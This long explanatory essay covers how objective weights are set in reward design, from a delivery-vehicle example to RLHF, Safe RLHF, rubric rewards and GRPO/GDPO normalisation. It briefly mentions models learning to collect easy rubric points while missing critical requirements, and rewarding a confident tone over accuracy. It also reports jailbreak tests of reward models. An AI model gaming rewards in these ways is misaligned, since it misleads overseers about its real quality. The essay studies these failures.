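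People still chose the numbers. The group ran experiments to tune the weight on how a trip ends. That weight multiplies both the reward for arriving, which is at most 1, and the penalty for a crash, which is −1 at full speed. If only these two terms count and a parked car gets 0, one trip that earns the full reward offsets one full-speed crash, however large the weight is. The rewards and penalties along the way shift this balance, so these two terms alone don't give the full accepted crash rate. Still, raising a weight labelled as the one for crashes need not make the reward any stricter about them.

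Designers were still tuning rewards by observation in 2026, including those for the robotic guide dog Milo. The courier experiment from the same year showed that penalties can improve driving, but not whether the penalties were the right size.

### Who should choose the rate

In these projects the engineers decide how much of one objective to give up for another, mainly because they wrote the code. They know best how a change in the reward affects training, but that gives them no special authority to decide how much danger a pedestrian should face so that a parcel arrives sooner.

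Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents. They add that the right balance may differ between regions, and even for the same car in different places. Vamplew and colleagues argue that any decision that affects several groups involves several objectives. The delivery company's single safety score, for example, could combine danger to its own cargo with danger to people on the street, and those people might want the two weighted very differently.

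Studies of reward design differ in who decides what behaviour the reward should produce. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simulated driving to produce the behaviour they themselves preferred. There was no correct reward to compare theirs with, so the researchers counted violations such as collisions and leaving the road. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a simpler task to satisfy someone else's preferences. The second setup is closer to what a delivery company needs, because the person who decides is separate from the person who writes the reward.

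One reason to let customers decide is that they pay for the service and know how much a quick delivery is worth to them. But they get the benefit of speed while people on the street bear much of the risk. If those people alone set the rate, they might prefer that the vehicle hardly moved.

Regulators can represent both groups. Knox and colleagues describe data that California collects on test cars, such as the distance driven between takeovers by a safety driver and reports of each collision. These data measure results on the road, and the company still chooses the weights. Very different events can also count the same, since the distance between takeovers does not reflect how hard the driving was or how serious an accident the safety driver prevented.

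Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every objective in money, so that designers can add them up without separate weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone costs $11.60, and a shortcut that carries this risk is worth taking only if it saves more than that. This exchange rate comes from a public body, and anyone can check it. But a single total for everyone still ignores who gains and who bears the risk, so a saving for the customer can offset danger to a pedestrian.

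The most defensible arrangement is probably for a public authority to set a minimum safety standard, and for the company and its customers to choose among the ways of driving that meet it. Engineers would then have to show that both the reward and the trained vehicle meet the standard. The authority would still face the trade-off when deciding how much safety to require, but those who profit from speed could not decide alone how much risk others should bear.

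Decision analysts have procedures for groups that disagree. In one that Parnell and Trainor describe, each person spreads 100 points over the objectives, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again. If differences remain, the analysts record them and test whether they would change the choice. In an example from the British guide, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60% and lowering two others puts a different option first. For the delivery vehicle, managers who want w at 0.6 and 0.7 would both choose trip A, so they don't need to settle their dispute, but a colleague who wants 0.4 would choose trip B. The test takes more work when the options are policies, since the company may have to train a new policy for each set of weights.

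### Why a coefficient is hard to question

Few people outside the engineering team could discuss this trade-off if they saw only the code. One line may set the collision penalty to −100, but the accepted crash rate also depends on the reward for a successful trip, the length of trips, and the penalty for waiting. These may be in different files that different people maintain.

Published descriptions are also often incomplete. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described the reward, how much later rewards count, when a trip ends and how long each time step lasts. They had to ask for the missing details in the other nine. A regulator or resident who wanted to check the trade-off would have the same difficulty and would probably get less help from the company.

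The reasons for a weight are lost even more easily. Parnell and Trainor point out that none of the usual methods for setting swing weights explicitly records why people chose them, although analysts often have to justify the weights to senior managers later. Their method places each measure in a grid by its importance and range, which preserves part of the reasoning. When the US Army used the method to compare its bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid.

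The delivery company could easily keep a similar record of each score's range, the swing question, who answered it and the resulting exchange rate. It could also state the accepted crash rate in kilometres per collision, because a city official or a cyclist can readily object to one crash every 105 kilometres, while hardly anyone can tell whether a penalty of −100 is reasonable.

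## How annotators settle the trade-off when a reward is learned from their judgments

Someone can look up a collision penalty of −100, but in some training methods nobody writes such a number. The delivery company could instead show people recordings of two trips, ask which was better, and train a reward model to predict their answers. The vehicle would then learn from the reward model's scores. Developers of language models often use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Annotators still trade one objective against another, but they do it in their heads each time they make a comparison.

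### From a verdict to a reward

An annotator compares two outputs, weighs the objectives privately and reports only which output is better. Suppose one annotator's judgments match a weight on speed of 0.8. Trip A at (9, 3) is then worth 7.8 and trip B at (3, 9) is worth 4.2, so the annotator chooses A. A second annotator, whose judgments match a weight of 0.55, values the trips at 6.3 and 5.7 and also chooses A. The company records the same answer from both, even though they weigh speed differently.

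The annotator may also be a language model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, describes a shift from human annotators to models that act as judges. These models have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, so length can become an unintended objective.

To turn verdicts into rewards, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

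P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the reported verdicts as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces

−log P(winner preferred to loser)

This expression contains neither the annotator's weights nor the separate scores, so training fits the reward model only to the verdicts. The model can still learn that recordings with hard braking tend to lose comparisons, because braking is visible in the recordings and helps predict the verdicts.

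### How a split can look like a mild preference

Suppose 60% of the company's annotators use a weight of 0.8 on speed and 40% use 0.2.

| Annotators | Trip A | Trip C | Trip B | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% with w = 0.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | A, C, B |
| 40% with w = 0.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 | B, C, A |

If everyone always reports the trip with the higher total, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each by 60 to 40. The company collects equally many verdicts on each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. At the best fit, the model's predicted wins for each trip add up to its actual wins. By symmetry C's reward is halfway between the other two, so if d is the gap between neighbouring trips, the condition for trip A is

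1 / (1 + e^−d) + 1 / (1 + e^−2d) = 0.6 + 0.6

The left side is the sum of A's predicted chances of beating B and C. The solution is d ≈ 0.27, which gives rewards of 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The majority thinks A is 3.6 points better than B, and the minority thinks it is 3.6 points worse. The fitted model rates A about 0.54 above B, and training on it pushes the vehicle towards A, the trip that 40% of the annotators like least.

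The verdicts on A against B don't show that the annotators were split. Annotators who all shared a weight of about 0.53, and chose with the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes, would also prefer A 60% of the time. In these verdicts, a deep disagreement about safety therefore looks the same as a slight shared preference for speed.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. When annotators are anonymous and must choose one of two outputs, their verdicts on a pair show only how the group leans overall. A 60 to 40 result in favor of output A could come from two camps with firm preferences, from identical annotators who are unsure, or from a population in which 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and flip a coin.

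Asking each person twice helps separate these cases. In the split population, nobody would change their answer, while among identical unsure people, 48% of second answers would differ from the first. To find out how many people have no preference, the company would have to let them say so.

The verdicts split 60 to 40 on all three pairs, which no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce. The fitted model predicts 63% for A against B and 57% for the other two pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that training in such cases finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data. The poor fit is a further clue that there are two camps, but it is not proof, since identical people who made mistakes 40% of the time on every pair would produce the same verdicts.

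Full rankings would be more informative than comparisons of two outputs. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), hidden groups of annotators can be identified only from rankings of at least three outputs. In the example, annotators would submit only the orders A, C, B and B, C, A, whereas random mistakes would normally produce other orders too.

Annotators often disagree in real data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons of answers, each judged by two screened experts, and finds that the experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements in two datasets to causes such as the length of an answer, its format, personal taste and whether a refusal was appropriate. Many of these disagreements reflect differences in what people want, and a developer who treats them as noise would average those differences away.

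### Why pooled comparisons work like an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which objective they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

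The condition that fixed d above requires predicted wins to match actual wins, so an option that wins more often must get a higher reward. Trip A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%, so A gets the highest reward and B the lowest.

A Borda count registers how often people prefer an option, but not how much. Suppose the majority's weight on speed is 0.55 instead of 0.8. Every verdict stays the same, and so does the fitted reward. But the average value of the trips across all annotators changes:

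| Weight of the majority | Average for A | Average for C | Average for B | Order of fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.36 | 6.00 | 5.64 | A, C, B |
| 0.55 | 5.46 | 6.00 | 6.54 | A, C, B |

In the second case, B is best on average because the minority cares strongly about safety and the majority is nearly indifferent. An algorithm would receive the same data in both cases, so it could not rank the trips correctly by average value in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot in general identify the option with the highest average value from comparisons, however many they collect. They also find that the fitted rewards usually rank the options correctly by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

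An average is not necessarily the right standard either, because it assumes that a point means the same to everyone. It also gives extra influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A company that wants to take strength of feeling into account needs evidence of it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a dataset in which annotators report on a three-step scale how strongly they prefer an answer. When annotators who agreed with one another reported stronger preferences, another annotator was more likely to agree with them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as further evidence of how strong their preferences are.

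The engineers who pick which outputs to compare also affect the trade-off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising the share of a third answer in the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data.

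When a reward is learned from comparisons, an option that few people strongly want can win. For example, if one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones, training on their comparisons favours medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the voting rule. In the delivery example, suppose the 40% who favour safety like B best and A least, but falsely report that C is better than B. Trip C would then win 70% of its comparisons, against 60% for A, and get the highest reward, so the minority would avoid the trip it likes least.

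### What happens when helpfulness and harmlessness share one reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without labels showing which criterion the annotators had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

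| Training data | Harmful answer preferred on jailbreaks | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The 25.1% rate resulted from combining the two sets of comparisons, and nobody chose it as acceptable. The mix of questions in a dataset can therefore set the trade-off between objectives, just as a written weight can.

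Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single reward. A wide range suggests that annotators judged the answer by different standards. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method thus detected the conflict between the two objectives without labels showing which one each annotator had been asked to judge.

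When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher fell from 30.5% to 20.3% in one version of the model and from 32.1% to 13.4% in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points in the first version and did not change in the second.

The method can recover how much annotators disagree about an answer, but not which objectives they disagree about or how much of one objective any of them would give up for another. It also assumes that the values annotators give two answers vary independently. In the delivery example they don't, because everyone who values trip A highly puts a low value on trip B.

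### Which qualities an overall score under-represents

Even annotators who agree with one another may give little weight to something important. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to rate language models' answers for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and a different group to check the same answers for ten types of error. They used 900 rated answers to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

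Refusing a reasonable request lowered annotators' opinion of an answer most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting material in the request had much smaller effects. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers, so the study cannot show how much people would have minded it.

These estimates are the closest thing to the annotators' private weights, but they combine what annotators care about with what they notice. Annotators can easily see a refusal but have to work to check a fact, so they may care a great deal about accuracy and still give a false answer a high score because they missed the error.

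A second experiment supports this explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either confidently or cautiously, then compared the annotators' error checks with more careful checks of their own. Annotators missed more factual errors in the confident answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this does not show which caused the other. A reward model trained on such judgments could therefore reward a confident tone as if it were accuracy.

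Asking annotators about each quality separately did not fully solve the problem. The researchers included some answers that models had written for a different request. These were irrelevant, but no more likely than the others to contain false statements. Annotators still marked them as less factual, probably because a poor first impression affected their other judgments.

### Separate labels and an adjustable penalty

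In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to stop annotators from trading helpfulness against harmlessness. Their annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to commit a murder could therefore come last for helpfulness and first for harmlessness.

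Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference may therefore have come from annotators weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data, in which a higher cost means a more harmful answer. They then trained the language model to maximise average helpfulness subject to

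average cost + d ≤ 0

The researchers choose d, and a larger d requires safer answers. To enforce the limit, training maximises helpfulness minus λ times cost. As training proceeds, λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The delivery company could use the same method to get the fastest driving with an average safety score of at least 5. Making one trip A for every two trips C meets the limit exactly, with an average speed of 7. Among these trips, each extra point of safety lowers speed by one point, so λ settles at 1. The limit and the available trips determine this exchange rate, regardless of how much anyone values a point of safety.

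Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable penalty with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Fixed penalties of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable penalty. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The separate labels don't account for all of this drop, because the later rounds also included new prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

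The method moves the main trade-off from the annotators to whoever sets the threshold d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes this threshold as fixed in advance, with only the multiplier changing during training. When annotators rank two answers for harmlessness, they still have to decide privately whether, for example, a privacy violation is worse than an insult.

The limit also applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF cannot guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version that does so with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

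In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the separate labels but return to explicit weights. They train language models on a different set of comparisons for each objective, and the user specifies the weights.

### Ratings and rubrics

Annotators can also rate each output on several attributes, such as speed and safety for a trip. Ratings show how much two outputs differ as well as which is better, but people use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest rating 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. When annotators in the same study made comparisons instead, the resulting rankings agreed more closely.

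Attribute ratings can also lose information about the annotators. *Whose Gold?* notes that HelpSteer2, a public dataset of attribute ratings, contains only combined scores for each attribute, with no record of who gave which rating. Its users can choose new weights for the attributes but cannot tell whether the annotators disagreed.

A rubric breaks the judgment down further into a checklist of criteria. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a weighted sum of the results becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question and label every item by importance. The researchers then set the weights at 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

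With these weights, four optional items are worth 1.2 points, more than one essential item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model in training can therefore learn to collect easy points while missing a critical requirement. One remedy it describes is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so good style cannot make up for such a failure. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a different weakness of summing scores, which treats related criteria as if they were independent. An answer might then earn credit for the right dose of the wrong drug. Its method adjusts each criterion's score according to the other criteria it depends on.

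### Who sets the weights in a rubric

Rubrics make the weights visible again, but many of the weights still come from informal judgment. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, combines 129 criteria using a fixed formula, and its designers set the formula's constants by judgment. The correct file type counts for 0.08% of the score, and a correct final calculation counts for 10.36%. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses weights that its developers chose by testing alternatives. These weights vary by task type, so the trade-off between objectives can be different for harmless requests than for risky ones.

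Other developers weight every criterion equally. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which, with equal weights, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They use a language model to set the weights instead. For each request, the model compares the criteria two at a time to judge which matters more. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two judgments agree. An algorithm then calculates weights from the comparisons, and the model reconsiders its choices if they contradict one another too much.

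People who judge importance tend to ignore the range of outcomes, but that matters less here, since an answer either meets a criterion or fails it. Yang and colleagues tested the resulting weights on six benchmarks of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Scoring with these weights identified the better answer more reliably than scoring with equal weights or the other weighting methods they tried. But the marks show only which answer is better, not how much each criterion should count, so the tests check the weights only indirectly.

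Numerical scores bring back the problem of scale. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that express their confidence as a number instead of answering yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 20 points on average and meeting another raises it by 5, the first counts four times as much even when their weights are equal. A criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by this average rise.

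Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion had the same average rise. They used the correct judgments for each criterion to do this, but the results got worse. On one dataset, the share of groups of answers that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Stretching a small rise also magnifies the judge's mistakes on that criterion. They got better results by limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers. Their correct ranking counts how many criteria an answer meets, so the experiment tests whether the scoring preserves the intended equal weights, not whether the weights should be equal.

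*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the criteria fixed, neither changing the weights nor changing how the scores were combined consistently improved results. The choice of criteria mattered more. But even the simplest version tested weighted criteria by importance on a scale of 1 to 5, so the result suggests that refining reasonable weights adds little. This is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues that equal weights can do harm.

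### The case for an overall judgment

One argument for overall verdicts is that the right trade-off depends on the situation, and people take this into account without having to explain how. An annotator who watches the recordings can prefer trip A on the industrial road and trip C outside the school, though no fixed weights produce both preferences. A reward model trained on the verdicts can learn this pattern if its input also shows the street.

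Some evidence suggests that a judge does better by weighing stated criteria flexibly than by adding them up with fixed weights or relying on an unguided impression. Gunjal and colleagues compared their weighted checklist with a version in which the judge read the whole checklist and then gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced the best results overall, and they describe fixed sums as potentially brittle, though easier to interpret. A judge that gave a single score without any checklist did considerably worse.

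The reply is a good argument against fixed weights, but not against separate labels. Yang and colleagues calculate new weights for every request, and *MiCRo* (2025) models annotators as several groups whose influence varies with the request. Both let the trade-off depend on context and keep some of its parts visible.

An overall preference also doesn't show whether the annotator used good judgment or a shortcut. Someone who prefers the slower trip because of the school gives the same answer as someone who prefers it because the recording is clearer. The company could ask its annotators to rate speed and safety as well as give an overall preference. It could then check whether they give safety more weight near schools, and decide whether that is the trade-off it wants.

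## How language-model training merges several rewards

Developers of language models often use several rewards to score the same answer. Reward models may score it for helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge may check it against a rubric, and simple programs can test whether it is correct, follows a required format and stays within a length limit. The training algorithm needs one number per answer. A common method is to add the rewards and divide by a measure of their spread, but both steps can erase differences between answers.

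### How GRPO scores an answer

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. It works as follows for each training question.

1. The model writes several answers, for instance four or sixteen.
2. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, using weights if the developers have set any.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
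4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals are spread.

The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than expected, and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

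Suppose the delivery company trains its vehicle this way and samples four trips to the same address: A at (9, 3), B at (3, 9), C at (6, 6), and a slow and careless trip D at (4, 4). With equal weights the totals are 6, 6, 6 and 4. Their mean is 5.5 and their standard deviation is 1, so A, B and C each get an advantage of 0.5 and D gets −1.5. The vehicle learns to avoid D. If the group had contained only A, B and C, every advantage would have been zero and the vehicle would have learned nothing.

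### What the sum and the division each erase

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, examines what GRPO does with several rewards. Its smallest example has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The table shows the two answers' advantages under GRPO, under a variant that skips the division, and under the paper's own method, also called GDPO.

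| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, from different rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a group of two, GRPO gives an answer that meets both requirements no more credit for beating a complete failure than an answer that meets only one. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards, which with two answers keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Larger groups also preserve the relative distances between the totals.

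The last row has a different cause. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1 when the rewards are added, so skipping the division cannot separate them.

### Normalising each reward before adding

GDPO normalises the rewards before adding them, rather than after. For each reward, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. Finally, it normalises the sums over all the answers in the batch of questions, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also normalised the objectives so that differences in scale would not unbalance them.

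GDPO restores the difference between meeting one requirement and meeting two, but it still adds the rewards together. Suppose one reward is always 1 minus the other. Its mean is then 1 minus the other's mean, and the two standard deviations are the same. For an answer that scores r on the first reward, the advantage on the second is

[(1 − r) − (1 − mean)] / standard deviation = −(r − mean) / standard deviation

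This is the advantage on the first reward with its sign reversed. At equal weights the two advantages cancel for every answer, however many answers the group contains. The batch step doesn't help, because the batch average is already zero when all groups are the same size.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO with an example in which three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. The advantages are non-zero for each reward separately (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on one; −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the other), but training uses their sum, which is zero for all three answers, as in GRPO.

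The methods differ when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.7 on the first reward and 0.3 on the second, GDPO keeps 0.4 times the first reward's advantage before the batch step. GRPO's division restores that advantage to full size, and would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The division therefore also removes information about how strongly the weights favour one objective.

### An exchange rate that changes with the group

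The same reasoning applies to rewards that aren't exact opposites, which they rarely are. Within one group, GDPO ranks answers by a weighted sum of their original scores, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation. In the group of four trips, speed and safety have the same standard deviation, so A, B and C tie again, at 0.19 each before the batch step.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that GRPO cannot distinguish between mixes of rewards with the same total, and that normalising each reward separately removes this particular limit. Separate normalisation changes the slope of the lines of equal total, so that the slope depends on the other answers in the group.

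Scaling each reward separately, as GDPO does, can distort what the company wanted. Suppose the vehicle makes only two trips, one scoring 7 for speed and 3 for safety, the other 6 for speed and 9 for safety. With equal weights their totals are 5 and 7.5, so GRPO favours the much safer trip. Under GDPO, the faster trip gets 0.71 for speed and −0.71 for safety, and the safer trip gets the reverse. Both sums are zero, so GDPO favours neither trip. One point of speed has offset six points of safety, although the company's weights treat a point of each as equal.

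Unlike the tie between trips A and B, this reversal is an error by the company's own standard. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which GRPO assigns two language-model answers the same advantage, while GDPO ranks the less correct one higher because of its format. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes GDPO as a form of implicit reward weighting.

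GDPO normalises each reward separately, but other rewards can still outweigh safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, notes that an attempt with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage under GDPO if its other rewards are high enough.

One way to keep the trade-off between rewards steady is to estimate each reward's mean and standard deviation once, near the start of training, and use those figures from then on, as *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does.

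### How GDPO performed in tests

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must call outside programs with the right names and settings. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 examples and sampled four answers to each question. Each answer received one reward of 0 or 1 for its format and another from −3 to 3 for the calls themselves.

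On average over five training runs, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy on a public benchmark with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. The larger model reached 40.9% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 39.2% with GRPO, and formatted 82.2% of its answers correctly, compared with 81.6%.

The smaller model was also trained using GRPO without the division. This variant distinguishes more groups of rewards than GRPO does, but the model reached only 29.3% accuracy and never produced the right format. So preserving more distinctions between totals is not enough to improve training.

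The scales of the rewards may explain part of GDPO's gain. Correctness can change the total by six points and format by only one, so the plain sum favours correctness, and GDPO's normalisation largely evens this out. The experiment therefore changes the relative weight of the rewards as well as the algorithm. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar imbalance when they rewarded a model for confidence and for agreement among its answers. Adding the two rewards before normalising lowered accuracy, and the confidence reward influenced the updates about ten times as much as the agreement reward.

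Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which are words or word fragments. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
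|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

After training, every model wrote far shorter answers and solved fewer AIME problems. GDPO did better on both objectives on this test, losing less accuracy and keeping closer to the length limit.

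Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons but was more accurate in only ten. GRPO was slightly more accurate with the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH (94.1% against 93.9%) and Olympiad Bench (60.2% against 59.7%), and with Qwen3 on AMC (85.2% against 84.3%) and Minerva (52.4% against 51.9%). The two methods were equally accurate with Qwen3 on MATH. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds for length but not for accuracy.

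In a programming test with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. On science questions, Liang and colleagues measured overall scores of 45.0 for GDPO and 41.4 for GRPO with one model, 63.3 and 63.2 with another, and 68.0 and 68.7 with a third. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) reports average accuracy over seven runs of 0.446 for GDPO and 0.397 for GRPO with three rewards. With a fourth reward, GRPO matched or slightly exceeded GDPO.

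### Why halving a weight barely changed behaviour

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights could make a model prioritize correctness over length. The length limit here roughly corresponds to speed in the delivery vehicle example. They kept the weight on correctness at 1, lowered the weight on length in steps to 0.25, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model separately at each weight. They then repeated the series but gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the share of AIME answers over the limit.

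| Weight on length | GRPO, any short answer paid | GDPO, any short answer paid | GRPO, only if correct | GDPO, only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Under the original rule, halving the weight had little effect, and reducing it to a quarter still left at least 95% of answers within the limit. Changing the rule had a much larger effect, even with the weight unchanged. At a weight of 1, the new rule also raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% for GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% for GDPO.

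They attribute this to difficulty, since a model can learn to be brief far more easily than it can learn to solve competition problems. The arithmetic of the total reward suggests why the weight had so little effect. A short answer earns the length weight for certain, plus 1 if it is correct, so a long answer earns more on average only if

chance of success when long − chance of success when short > weight on length

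Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% of the time with a long one. The long answer adds 0.2 to the model's expected reward for correctness, which is less than any of the four weights, so the short answer has the higher expected total reward under all four.

If only correct answers can earn the length reward, a short attempt earns 0.1 × (1 + weight) on average, or at most 0.2. A long attempt earns 0.3 on average, so it now earns more than a short one at all four weights.

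GRPO's division by the standard deviation further reduces the weight's effect on hard problems. If all 16 answers are wrong, their total rewards differ only in the length reward. Halving the length reward's weight halves both the differences between the totals and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and still push the model towards shorter answers. Under the changed rule, none of these answers receives any reward, so they no longer push the model towards brevity.

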